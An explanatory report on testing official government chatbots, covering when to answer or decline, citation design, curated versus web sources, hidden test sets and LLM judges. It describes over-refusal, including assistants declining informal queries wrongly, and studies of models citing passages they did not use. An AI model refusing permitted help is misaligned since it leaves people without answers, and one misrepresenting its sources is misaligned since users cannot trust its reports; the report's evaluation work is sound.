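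This reply asks for one fact, which the user can probably find on the job offer. It also gives the limit and the reporting duty straight away, so someone who leaves without answering still has the most important information. The winter fuel answer should have included a similar question about the pensioner's other income.

Suppose the user replies that the pay is £145 after tax, plus overtime in some weeks, and the search finds nothing about overtime. The chatbot could give this partial answer:

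> Your normal pay of £145 a week is under the £150 limit. The guidance we found does not explain how overtime counts, so we cannot tell you whether you would keep the grant in weeks when you earn more than £150. You must report the job to the carer's grant office within 14 days of starting, or you may have to repay the grant. You can ask about overtime when you report it.

This answer states exactly which point is missing, and it does not open with "Yes". The user has to contact the office anyway, so the handover adds little work. The chatbot should give the office's phone number and opening hours with the answer.

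### Checking figures by fixed rules

Numbers are easier to check than sentences. When a model wrote an answer for the Tlaxcala assistant, ordinary software checked that every amount of money in it appeared in the retrieved record. If an amount didn't, the assistant would discard the answer and show the official template instead. The assistant handled 89% of real queries without letting a model write freely, mostly by filling in templates from official records or showing menus.

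Cruz Degante planted 40 wrong figures to test this check. The check caught them all and raised no false alarms on 40 clean answers. Two state analysts who had not helped build the system reviewed all 40 answers that the model wrote in real use. They found no invented fees, although with so few answers the true rate could be almost 9%. Three of the answers they reviewed left out a minor detail that was not a number.

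The check only confirms that an amount appears somewhere in the record. If a licence costs 400 pesos to obtain and 250 to renew, an answer that swaps the two would pass. A fee from the wrong procedure, or one that changed last week, would also pass. An agency could apply the same method to income limits and deadlines, but to catch a swap it would have to label each stored number with what it refers to.

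### When declining does harm

When a chatbot declines to answer, people who can't afford an adviser may lose the only help they were going to get that day, while people who can afford one lose a few minutes. Majithia and colleagues similarly argue that a model which abstains too often leaves people to find the answer themselves. In Tlaxcala, the assistant declined 48 real queries, four of them wrongly, in each case because the user had written in very informal language. If that pattern is common, cautious chatbots will turn away more of the people who find official language hardest.

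Handing over does not guarantee a right answer either. Suppose the person at the other end is right with probability q, and reaching them costs w points in time and trouble. The threshold becomes:

p > q − w / (1 + k)

With k = 9, w = 0.5 and staff who are right 95% of the time, the chatbot should answer when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If staff are right only 56% of the time, as they were in the Canadian audit's calls about benefits, the threshold drops to 51%.

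Bad phone service does not always justify a guess from the chatbot. People who can't get through often can't check an answer either, so they also have the most to lose from a wrong one. The agency can also improve the phone service, which the formula treats as fixed. Until it does, a partial answer with the relevant form and a link to the rule is usually better than a guess or a bare refusal.

If nobody answers the phone, a handover has the same effect as a refusal. The user still has to decide whether to take the job or file the form, and may do nothing until it is too late. In that case h could be as high as k, and declining would be as bad for the user as a wrong answer. Agencies should therefore find out how many of the people they hand over reach someone and get an answer. Without that figure, they are guessing at h, and a low error rate may only mean that the chatbot sends difficult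 questions to a phone line that nobody answers.

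## What must a citation show?

A link to the rule helps only if users can check the answer against what it opens. Official chatbots commonly put links under their answers, but a link may open a long web page or the exact sentence that answers the question.

### Four things a citation can do

The simplest citation names a page. For the carer, that might be a link below the chatbot's answer to the main guidance on the carer's grant. She then has to find the relevant sentences herself, and may stop reading too soon.

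A better citation points to the passage that supports a particular claim. It might open the page at "Working while you claim" and highlight the sentence that states the £150 limit.

A citation can also show that the passage is in force and applies where the user lives. Users need the date the rule took effect and the area it covers, since the date of the last edit doesn't prove either. Scotland, for example, has its own winter heating payment for pensioners, so a current passage about the winter fuel payment in England could mislead someone in Glasgow.

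Finally, a citation can lead the reader from the guidance to the law. The pension contributions that affect the carer's limit appear only in the regulation, which an adviser or a tribunal could use even if the carer couldn't.

Published descriptions of three current assistants mention little beyond the first of these functions:

| | GOV.UK Chat | AI Answers, Canada | AVA, Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
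| Names a page | Yes, lists the pages used | Yes, usually one | Yes, links to the court's self-help pages |
| Points to the supporting passage | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Shows the date and area of the rule | Not described | Not described | Covers only Alaska; no date described |
| Leads to the law | Not described | Not described | Not described |

The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat puts its links in a section called "GOV.UK pages used in this answer". The list covers the whole answer, so users can't tell which page supports which sentence. The system already stores each passage with its headings, which should make it fairly easy to link to the relevant part of a page.

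Canada's AI Answers shows a single link under the words "Check your answer and take the next step". Its product manager, Gil Côté, explains why in *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a video from CSPS, the government's training school. He thinks a list of citations often confuses people about which one to trust. A single link is reasonable for a simple question, but it cannot support an answer that draws on several pages, such as one to the brewer's question about all the permissions she needs. The link also has to be specific, which it often wasn't in the trials.

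AI Answers declines to answer some questions that depend on jurisdiction. When Côté asked how old you need to be to get a driver's licence, it told him to check his provincial or territorial government's website and gave no citation. AVA avoids many jurisdiction problems by covering a single state. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes links to the court's self-help pages but does not mention links to statutes.

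ACUS also recommends that agencies that use automated tools keep offering other ways to access the underlying law, such as help from a person. People who have nobody to explain a regulation to them get little use from a link to it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Suppose a chatbot gives the carer five claims with six citations:

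| Claim | Cited passages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| You can earn up to £150 a week after tax. | "Working while you claim" and "Carer's grant: summary" | Both support it |
| You must report a new job within 14 days. | "Report a change" | Yes |
| If you don't, you may have to repay the grant. | "Report a change" | Yes |
| You can report the job online. | "Contact us" | Yes |
| Overtime does not count towards the limit. | "Working while you claim" | No, the passage doesn't mention overtime |

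Four of the five claims have support, so recall is 4/5, or 80%. Five of the six citations are useful, so precision is 5/6, or about 83%.

The unsupported claim is the one most likely to cost her money, even though both scores look respectable. The scores also don't reflect omissions. If the chatbot gave only the first claim, with its two citations, recall and precision would both be 100%. The omission would lower factual recall, which GOV.UK Chat's LLM judge measures. An answer that faithfully cites an outdated page could also score 100% on both citation measures.

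Citations for trivial statements can raise the scores too. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking how long a character was in a coma in *The Choice*. The response had five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", which told the user nothing new, but none for "three months", the answer to the question.

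Early systems did poorly on both measures. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and found average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in *Hallucination-Free?*. Although these tools searched professional legal databases, between 17% and 33% of their answers were wrong or cited a source that did not support them.

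Those results are now mainly of historical interest because companies have replaced the models. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, note that invented and mistaken references are becoming less common, but even the leading systems still produce some. Newer tests have examined whether the model used the source it cites and whether that source deserved a citation.

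### Did the model use the source?

A cited passage can support an answer that the model wrote without using it. A model might state the £150 limit from what it learned in training, then attach whichever passage seems to match. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the passage supports the claim and helped cause the model to make it.

This does the carer no harm as long as the remembered limit is right. But a model that relies on its memory may keep writing £150 even after the agency raises the limit to £160 and updates the page the model links to.

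Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation by giving Command R+, a large model built for RAG, questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then added a short phrase from the model's answer to a passage that had not supported it, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when they used an unrelated passage, and 57% of the time when they used a relevant one that it had previously ignored.

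In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with smaller models. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

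The basic model followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of its claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. These figures are much lower than 57%, but they don't show that citations have improved, because the models and the scoring were different.

Khan and Bhuyan also counted how often the models cited each passage without the planted words, a check that the 2024 experiment lacked. This made a large difference when they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for something else. The basic model cited those passages every time before the words were added, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that it already cited. Its citation rate of 79% to 90% with the planted words is therefore not evidence that the words attracted citations.

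Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding a model for correct answers did not make its citations more faithful. They compared the original model with three versions trained this way. Two cited sources about as faithfully as the original, and one was slightly less faithful. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

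These experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a source. They do not directly show where an answer came from, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that adding text might itself change how the model works. As another check, the researchers suggest altering the relevant fact in the source to see whether the answer changes.

The Government Digital Service says it instructs GOV.UK Chat's model to ignore its training data, but an instruction cannot guarantee that the model does so. The heading "GOV.UK pages used in this answer" may therefore imply more than anyone can verify. In 2024 the Government Digital Service called the feature "check this answer", which was safer because it told users what to do without claiming anything about how the model had worked.

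### Curated sources or the open web?

Einarsson and colleagues studied the other problem, source quality, before the relaunch of Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The government funds the service, but it is editorially independent. Iceland was about to hold a referendum, on 29 August 2026, on whether to resume EU membership talks.

The researchers used a language model to write 287 questions reflecting the public debate. Google's Gemini models answered each one twice, once from about 670 articles in the service's archive and once by searching the web. Experts had written the articles between 2011 and 2013, and nobody had updated them since. Five social science students with a background in European affairs judged 449 of the answers on seven criteria and flagged any source they considered unfit.

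| | Curated archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Possible reasons for a flag | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |
| Factually accurate, when the question was answered | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, when the question was answered | 87% | 72% |

The model answered far more questions with the web search than with the archive. Of the 179 questions that reviewers judged in both versions, it answered 82 only with the web search and eight only with the archive. But 87% of the archive answers that failed to address the question stated that the archive had too little material.

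The flag rates of 6% and 35% are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag an archive article only for being out of date. Even on its own, 35% is high. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers most often objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports where a primary source was available. However, usually only one reviewer had judged the source, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times.

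Web answers with flagged sources did about as well as the others on readability, scope and freedom from hallucinations, so someone reading only the text would probably not have noticed a problem with the sources.

In a separate test, listing preferred sites in the model's instructions raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%. The mix of sources also varied between nearly identical setups. The service's web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, but in the separate test RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. An agency that wants to exclude unreliable sites should therefore block them in software.

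If a chatbot uses only a curated collection, users get no answer on anything the collection doesn't cover, and some answers may be out of date. Searching the open web gives them more answers, but they can't be sure anyone has vetted the sources. An approved list also gives its owner a good deal of power, which Einarsson and colleagues consider uncomfortable for a public body. That power matters little for a question about a passport fee, which the government sets, but much more for a contested subject such as EU membership, or for America.gov's answers about vaccines.

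GOV.UK Chat's collection is also curated, but it is much larger than Iceland's archive and changes daily, so it should have fewer gaps. For questions about rights and deadlines, an official chatbot should normally answer only from such a collection. If it finds nothing there, it can say so and link to an outside body without writing an answer from that body's website.

### Do people open the links?

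Most people don't seem to check citations. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even then, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. The study was small, and people with money at stake might check more.

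The design of source links can affect how often people click them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), an experiment with US adults, most participants did not open the original sources. They clicked an average of 0.85 times when they had to expand a list to see the sources, and 0.32 times when they could preview a source by hovering over it. Fewer clicks may not mean less checking, since some people may have learned enough from the preview.

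Users say they want links. In early tests by the Government Digital Service, some users followed links for reassurance, but its published findings from the pilots don't give the share of users who opened one. Respondents to a Canadian survey of more than 1,500 people wanted "simple citations", according to the Digital Government Hub (2025). Canada.ca's *Reference checklist for AI help applications* tells designers to make citation links highly visible.

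Visible links can increase trust in an answer whether or not they support it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated AI search results on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. Reference links increased trust in the results, and the increase was no smaller when the links were broken or invented. It was larger for people without a college degree. The effect varied by subject and was statistically clear for only three of the nine.

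*Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's preferences among AI answers, found that citations irrelevant to a claim raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports more encouraging results. People trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but trusted answers with random citations less than those with valid ones. Random citations may be easier to spot than invented ones that look plausible. Trust was the same with one citation as with five, which gives some support to Canada's choice of a single link.

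People seem to judge a chatbot's claims better when they can see the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot whose citations opened a window showing the steps and results behind each claim. These citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate than when the chatbot gave no explanation. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted to see the specific information that supported a claim, and some distrusted links because earlier ones had led to fake or missing websites.

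The carer is therefore more likely to notice a problem if the answer quotes the supporting sentence. If it gives only a link, she may trust the answer more and still not check it.

### Quoting the rule or paraphrasing it

GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers both mainly paraphrase. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat "re-articulates" guidance concisely. AI Answers is meant to keep to four sentences, and Côté says the aim is to distil the information, not repeat it all.

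Paraphrasing makes difficult rules, such as a statute's ban on "gainful employment", easier to read. A paraphrase can also combine several passages and use the details in the question. But each rewording can change a condition. "Must" may become "should", or "total taxable income" may become "income", which a reader may take to mean "pension".

A verbatim quotation keeps those words. If the winter fuel answer had quoted the rule about total taxable income directly below its "No", a pensioner with a part-time job would have been more likely to notice that the "No" might not apply. Software can also compare a quotation with the official page character by character, which it can't do with a paraphrase. This is a stricter test than checking that an amount appears somewhere in the record.

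An accurate quotation can still leave out a condition. A model can also quote a rule correctly but misapply it, as GPT-5.4 did with the Australian child care rule. Someone who asks AI Answers a question in Arabic would see only a translation of the rule unless the chatbot also showed the original, because it translates questions into English, answers them, and translates the answers back.

For limits, deadlines and exceptions, the best approach is probably to give a plain explanation with the official words beneath it. The carer's answer might look like this:

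> You can keep the grant if you earn £150 a week or less after tax ("You can earn up to £150 a week after tax", **Working while you claim**). If you take the job, you must report it within 14 days of starting ("Tell us within 14 days if you start a job, or you may have to repay the grant", **Report a change**). These rules have applied throughout the country since 6 April 2026. Pension contributions can affect the limit (see regulation 8).

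The model would write only the first paragraph. Software would copy the quotations from the stored pages, so the model could not alter them. Each heading would link to its passage. Staff would have to record the start date, the area and the regulation for each rule. Doing that for all of GOV.UK Chat's passages, of which there are about 700,000, would be an enormous job, so an agency could start with those that contain a deadline or an amount of money.

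## How can an agency test grounding before launch?

An agency can test its chatbot with questions whose correct answers its own experts have already written down. The test needs separate scores for grounding, accuracy against the law, completeness and abstention, and enough questions on serious matters to show that harmful mistakes are rare. A workable order is:

1. Collect real questions and sort them by the harm a wrong answer would do.
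2. Add questions that the chatbot should decline, correct or ask about.
3. Have lawyers or caseworkers write the points each answer needs and the errors that would fail it.
4. Hide some of the questions from the developers.
5. Use the other questions to test the search, the model and the whole system, and fix what fails.
6. Run the hidden questions and score the answers.
7. Compare the scores with release criteria set in advance.

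### Collecting the questions

Call logs and search logs both show what people want to know. However, staff often record calls in official language, and call logs leave out people who never got through. Search logs keep people's own words, but a search is often only two or three words long. An agency should use both, after removing personal details.

In a subcommittee's recommendations on AI for people without lawyers, the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026) advises testing tools with the people who will use them and warns that accuracy for the average user "does not equal safety for the most vulnerable". The test for the carer's grant should therefore include questions from people who write informally or are still learning the language.

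Privacy law sometimes rules out testing with real conversations. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes a plan for that situation. Researchers would write artificial cases on subjects such as disability grants for students, and caseworkers would correct them. The risk is that caseworkers will make the questions clearer than the public would.

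Language models can draft questions too, but people have to check them. When Liu and colleagues had a model write 4,354 questions from government pages, their two reviewers rejected about one in 17.

Staff should sort the test questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do. They should do this before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, so that nobody can downgrade a question because the chatbot got it wrong. Three levels are probably enough. A high-harm error could make someone lose a benefit, an appeal or a home, a medium-harm error leads to a wrong fee or a rejected form, and a low-harm error leads to a wasted trip.

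### Adding difficult questions

Logs contain few examples of some situations that cause trouble, so the agency has to write its own. These use the invented carer's grant:

| Difficulty | Question | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer in the sources | Does overtime count towards the limit? | Gives the limit, says the guidance doesn't cover overtime, and hands over |
| False premise | How do I claim the £500 carer's Christmas bonus? | Says it can find no such bonus |
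| Missing fact | I've been offered £165 a week. Can I keep the grant? | Asks whether that is before or after tax |
| Recently changed rule | How much can I earn now? (The limit rose to £160 last week.) | Gives £160 and the date it took effect |
| Another language | The original question about the part-time job, in Polish | Includes every condition in the English answer |

Questions at the edge of a rule are also useful tests. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for British government teams, gives the example of a benefit for people with incomes below £20,000, where one test case should have an income of exactly £20,000. For the carer's grant, the test should include people who earn exactly £150 and £151.

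An easy way to create a question with no answer in the chatbot's collection is to remove the record that answers it. Cruz Degante did this for ten questions in Tlaxcala and added ten more about state bodies that the collection didn't cover. The assistant declined nine of the 20, showed a menu for seven and presented the wrong procedure for four. It had declined all 25 questions that openly named a federal or municipal service, so a test with only obvious outside questions would have missed those four mistakes.

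### Writing the answer key

For each question, a lawyer or caseworker should list the required points and the fatal errors. A fatal error is one that could by itself cause the harm the agency is worried about, and it can be an omission. The key for the carer's question might look like this:

- **Required points:** she can earn up to £150 a week after tax; pension contributions can affect the limit; she must report the job within 14 days of starting.
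- **Fatal errors:** saying there is no limit; giving a wrong limit; leaving out the duty to report or giving a later deadline.

Graders should be able to mark each point with a yes or a no. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, finds that human graders often disagree widely about the overall mark for a piece of legal writing, but cites evidence from other fields that experts agree almost perfectly on yes-or-no criteria. Examiners also disagree about which mistakes should fail an answer outright, which is a good reason to decide this before marking starts.

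When the experts disagree about the law, the answer key should either accept any defensible answer or require the chatbot to tell the user that the point is unsettled. If someone finds a mistake in the key during marking, they should correct it, record the change and re-mark every affected answer.

The key makes it possible to score each answer in four ways. These are the scores for the chatbot's original answer, "You can keep your carer's grant if you earn £150 a week or less after tax":

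| Score | What the marker checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Do the retrieved passages support every claim? | Pass |
| Accuracy against the law | Does every claim agree with the statute and regulation? | Minor error, because it ignores pension contributions |
| Completeness | Does the answer include every required point? | Fatal omission of the duty to report |
| Correct abstention | Was the chatbot right to answer, ask or decline? | Pass |

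Someone marking accuracy against the law needs the regulation in front of them, not only the guidance.

### Keeping some questions hidden

Developers improve a chatbot by correcting it on the test questions it got wrong. If they continue until it gets every question right, the perfect score is little evidence of how it handles other questions. The 91 test questions for Alaska's probate assistant, AVA, had this weakness.

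The problem can arise even if nobody fixes individual answers. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a chatbot on the same 100 questions and picks the one with the highest score. If all ten are really 90% accurate, the winner will typically score about 94% by luck.

The agency should randomly split its test questions within each level of harm into a development set and a hidden set. Developers can use the development set as often as they like, while someone outside the team keeps the hidden set. If the chatbot fails the hidden test and the developers see the questions, those questions join the development set and the next attempt needs new ones.

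Cruz Degante used 60 questions to set his assistant's thresholds and 200 others to test it, and a software check found no overlap between the two sets. He still warned that some of his hand-written rules might fit the 200 questions too closely, because the same team had designed the rules and the test. He relied instead on the 380 real queries to judge how well the assistant would handle new ones.

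An agency that publishes its test can keep some questions private, as Majithia and colleagues did when they released three sets of CitizenQuery questions and withheld a fourth. They also warn that changes to government policy will make the expected answers outdated, so someone has to review those answers whenever the rules change.

### Finding where an error begins

The developers should use their share of the questions in three tests. In the first, they run only the search and check whether it finds every passage the answer needs. The carer's question needs at least two passages, "Working while you claim" and "Report a change". The search fails if it returns only one of them, however well that passage matches the question.

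Next, they skip the search and give the model the correct passages, as Liu and colleagues did to separate search errors from reading errors. Finally, they run the whole system as a member of the public would use it. The results for 300 questions might be:

| Test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 270 | 30 |
| Model with the correct passages | 291 | 9 |
| Whole system | 255 | 45 |

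The search and the model can explain at most 39 of the 45 failures, so at least six must have another cause. Irrelevant passages may have worsened the model's answers, or the final safety check may have blocked good ones. The team would do best to work on the search first, since it failed far more often than the model.

The team should also ask each question in several wordings. In Tlaxcala, Cruz Degante wrote ten pairs of questions about procedures open to everyone, with a detail about the person's work or income in the middle of the sentence. The detail should have made no difference, but only six pairs got consistent results. The team should run each wording more than once, since the answers may vary.

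### What the number of questions proves

A chatbot that makes no errors in a test may still make them afterwards. To find out how high its error rate could be, one can ask what rate would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time. If p is the error rate and n is the number of independent questions:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. For larger tests, it is close to 3 divided by n.

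| Questions, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that a chatbot with a 2% error rate gets a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 72% |
| 91 | 3.2% | 16% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Even a perfect score on AVA's short list of 16 questions would be compatible with a true error rate of one in six. Some published bounds are a little higher because they come from a two-sided interval. For 40 answers without an error, Cruz Degante gives a bound of 8.8%, while the formula here gives 7.2%.

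If the chatbot makes one error in 300 questions, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and with three errors it is about 2.6%.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and resemble the ones people will ask. Different wordings of one question are not independent, because the chatbot may get them all right or all wrong together. If a team asks 60 questions in five wordings each, then in the worst case 300 correct answers support only the upper bound that 60 would, 4.9%. Questions from the same person can also share a subject and a style. The first public trial by the Canada.ca Experience Office drew its 1,763 questions from 1,227 sessions, so some people asked more than one.

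A result for the whole test is also weak evidence about any one subject. If 300 questions cover 20 benefits equally, each benefit has 15 questions, and a perfect score on those 15 still leaves an upper bound of 18% on the error rate for that benefit. The US standards institute, NIST, has tested a statistical method for estimating a model's accuracy on questions beyond those in a test. The method also estimates each question's difficulty, which could help an agency see whether a few hard questions account for most of the errors.

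An agency that includes extra high-harm questions in its test has to weight the results by each group's share of the public's questions when it reports an overall error rate. Suppose half the test questions are high-harm, and the chatbot gets 2% of those and 6% of the others wrong. The simple average is 4%. But if only a tenth of the public's questions are high-harm, the error rate in use will be 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.6%.

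### Can a language model mark the answers?

Using an LLM to grade the chatbot's answers makes it practical to repeat a test after every change, but the LLM makes mistakes, so the agency has to compare its grades with those given by people.

Nagl finds that the most effective way to bring the judge's scores closer to those of human experts is to give it a key written for the particular question. A judge with only general instructions may be useless. In one study he reviews, such a judge's scores had almost no correlation with those of legal experts.

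Even when a model grades with an answer key, its agreement with human graders varies. *GradeLegal* (2026) reports that GPT-5, given a sample solution and a marking scheme, agreed with the human marks on a German public-law exam about as well as people agreed with each other. The agreement score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, that score came from only 16 exam scripts, and Nagl reports a score of 0.60 for criminal law.

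In *BenGER* (2026), another German study, an automated judge gave almost the same average mark as the human markers. But its marks for whether the legal result was correct had a correlation with theirs of 0.76 for solutions written by people and only 0.62 for those written by models. The lower figure is the relevant one for an official chatbot, because a model writes all its answers.

Some agencies prefer small models that run on their own computers, for privacy, but these may not be good enough to judge a chatbot's answers. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compares ten LLM judges with licensed Korean lawyers on 44 problems. Strong commercial models agreed substantially with the lawyers, while weaker open models agreed much less.

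The most worrying result comes from a Polish study in which AI models wrote judgments for the exam taken by candidates for the country's public-procurement appeals board. Nagl reports that an LLM judge, which had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three of these judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), notes that the best model's judgments looked so much like real ones that a non-expert might have thought a professional wrote them. Three judgments are a small sample, but they show that polished writing can hide a fatal error from an LLM judge as well as from a user.

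*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human raters on short questions about statutes, which are closer to a chatbot's work. Both graded the answers against an agency's official ones. They agreed 88% of the time, but this judge was too strict rather than too lenient. It passed 62% of the answers, while the people passed 72%, and it tended to reject correct answers that were less specific than the official one.

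### Correcting the judge's pass rate

If an agency knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the pass rate. Take a judge that passes 98% of accurate answers and 40% of inaccurate ones. If a is the chatbot's true accuracy, then:

pass rate = 0.98a + 0.40(1 − a) = 0.40 + 0.58a

A pass rate of 92% therefore means:

a = (0.92 − 0.40) / 0.58 = 0.897, or about 90%

The judge's pass rate would understate the chatbot's progress. If the chatbot's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, the pass rate would rise only from about 81% to 92%.

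Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain that a judge like this overstates low accuracy and understates very high accuracy. This judge passes 40% of inaccurate answers and rejects 2% of accurate ones, so its mistakes cancel out when the true accuracy is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%. Below that, the inaccurate answers it passes outnumber the accurate ones it rejects.

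To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to mark a set of answers that the judge also marks, called the calibration set. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten accurate and ten inaccurate answers, then adding more of whichever kind leaves more uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same correction and assumes that the calibration answers are independent of the test answers.

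The uncertainty can be large. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers and passes 92%, and its error rates are estimated from 100 accurate and 100 inaccurate answers marked by people. By Lee and colleagues' method, the 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's accuracy runs from about 85% to 97%. If people simply marked 200 randomly chosen answers and found 90% accurate, the interval would be about 86% to 94%. Hand marking would be more precise. It would also take less work, because people would have to mark about 1,000 answers to find 100 inaccurate ones from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues show that using a judge can beat human marking alone in some conditions, but the judge has to be better than the one in this example.

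The correction also becomes unstable if the judge can barely tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With the judge above, a one-percentage-point change in the pass rate shifts the estimated accuracy by 1.7 points. If that judge passed 80% of inaccurate answers instead of 40%, the same change would shift the estimate by 5.6 points.

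If an agency changes the chatbot's model, it can reuse its calibration set only if the judge makes the same mistakes on the new model's answers as on the old model's. The difference *BenGER* found between human and model writing suggests that the agency needs to check this.

The correction estimates how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers were inaccurate, this judge would reject 60 of them and pass the other 40, along with 882 accurate answers. A judge is therefore useful for comparing versions during development, but people should mark every high-harm answer in the final test.

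### Release criteria by level of harm

If a chatbot gets 98% of 900 routine questions right but only 60% of 100 questions about deadlines, its overall accuracy is 94.2%. It would pass a 90% target even though two in five of its deadline answers were wrong.

An agency could instead set a limit for each level of harm:

| Harm | Examples | Hidden questions answered | Fatal errors allowed | 95% upper bound on the fatal error rate |
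|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Appeal deadlines, entitlement, repayments | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Medium | Fees, forms, documents | 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Low | Opening hours, addresses | 60 | 3 | 12.4% |

The numbers are proposals, and officials who deal with the consequences of mistakes may want different ones. The 1% limit matches the earlier example in which a wrong appeal deadline cancelled out 99 right answers. The table counts only questions the chatbot answers, so if it answers 88% of high-harm questions, the agency needs to ask about 341 to get 300 answers.

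The limit for high-harm questions can fail a chatbot that meets the 1% target. A chatbot that makes a fatal error once in 200 answers, half the target rate, would answer 300 questions without one only 22% of the time. A larger test is less likely to fail a good system. With about 473 answers, the agency could allow one fatal error and still have an upper bound of 1% on the fatal error rate.

Besides limiting fatal errors, the agency needs a minimum answer rate and a minimum share of required points for each level, since a chatbot could avoid every fatal error by declining every question. For questions with no answer in the sources, it could require the chatbot to invent nothing in 60 attempts, which gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the rate of invented answers. It should also check each language separately, because good English results can hide poor Polish answers in a combined score.

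An agency can sometimes launch a chatbot that fails on one subject without waiting for a better model. If nearly all the fatal errors concern appeals, the agency can send those questions to a person and let the chatbot answer the rest, after testing this setup with fresh questions. It will have to confirm that the software recognises questions about appeals that don't use the word, such as "They turned me down, what now?"

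### What official guidance requires

Official guidance generally supports this approach but leaves most of the numbers to each agency. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), which introduced the British framework from a group of government testers, distinguishes testing the whole system from evaluating the model inside it. Boban recommends setting targets during planning, testing more rigorously where the possible harm is greater, and ending with a report that recommends whether to launch. Teams should test again whenever the model or the data changes.

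The framework is voluntary, and Boban describes it as a living tool that departments can adapt. It does not set a number of questions or a maximum error rate. In one of its sample results, a system passes because it met a single accuracy target of 90%. The target is only an illustration, but a busy team could easily copy it. Separate limits for each level of harm would better fit the framework's advice to match testing to risk.

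US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found that some agencies had complied, some had reclassified their systems and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

It's unclear whether the rule covers an official chatbot. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Someone who lets an appeal deadline pass because of a chatbot's answer has acted on that answer, with a serious legal effect, though an agency could argue that its chatbot only provides information. Where the rule does apply, it requires tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes but sets no error rate.

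Other American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for testing language models. For courts, *Responsible by design*, a training session involving the National Center for State Courts, covers testing before and after launch and how the acceptable error rate depends on a tool's use and audience. The State Justice Institute summarises a guide to court chatbots that recommends recruiting real users to test them before launch. User testing can reveal confusing wording, but experts still need to mark the answers.

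### The cost for a small court or town

Running hundreds of test questions is cheap, even for a small court, but the expert time is expensive. AVA's builder reported a price of about 11 cents for 20 questions in one configuration. At that rate, running 300 questions in five wordings each would cost a little over eight dollars.

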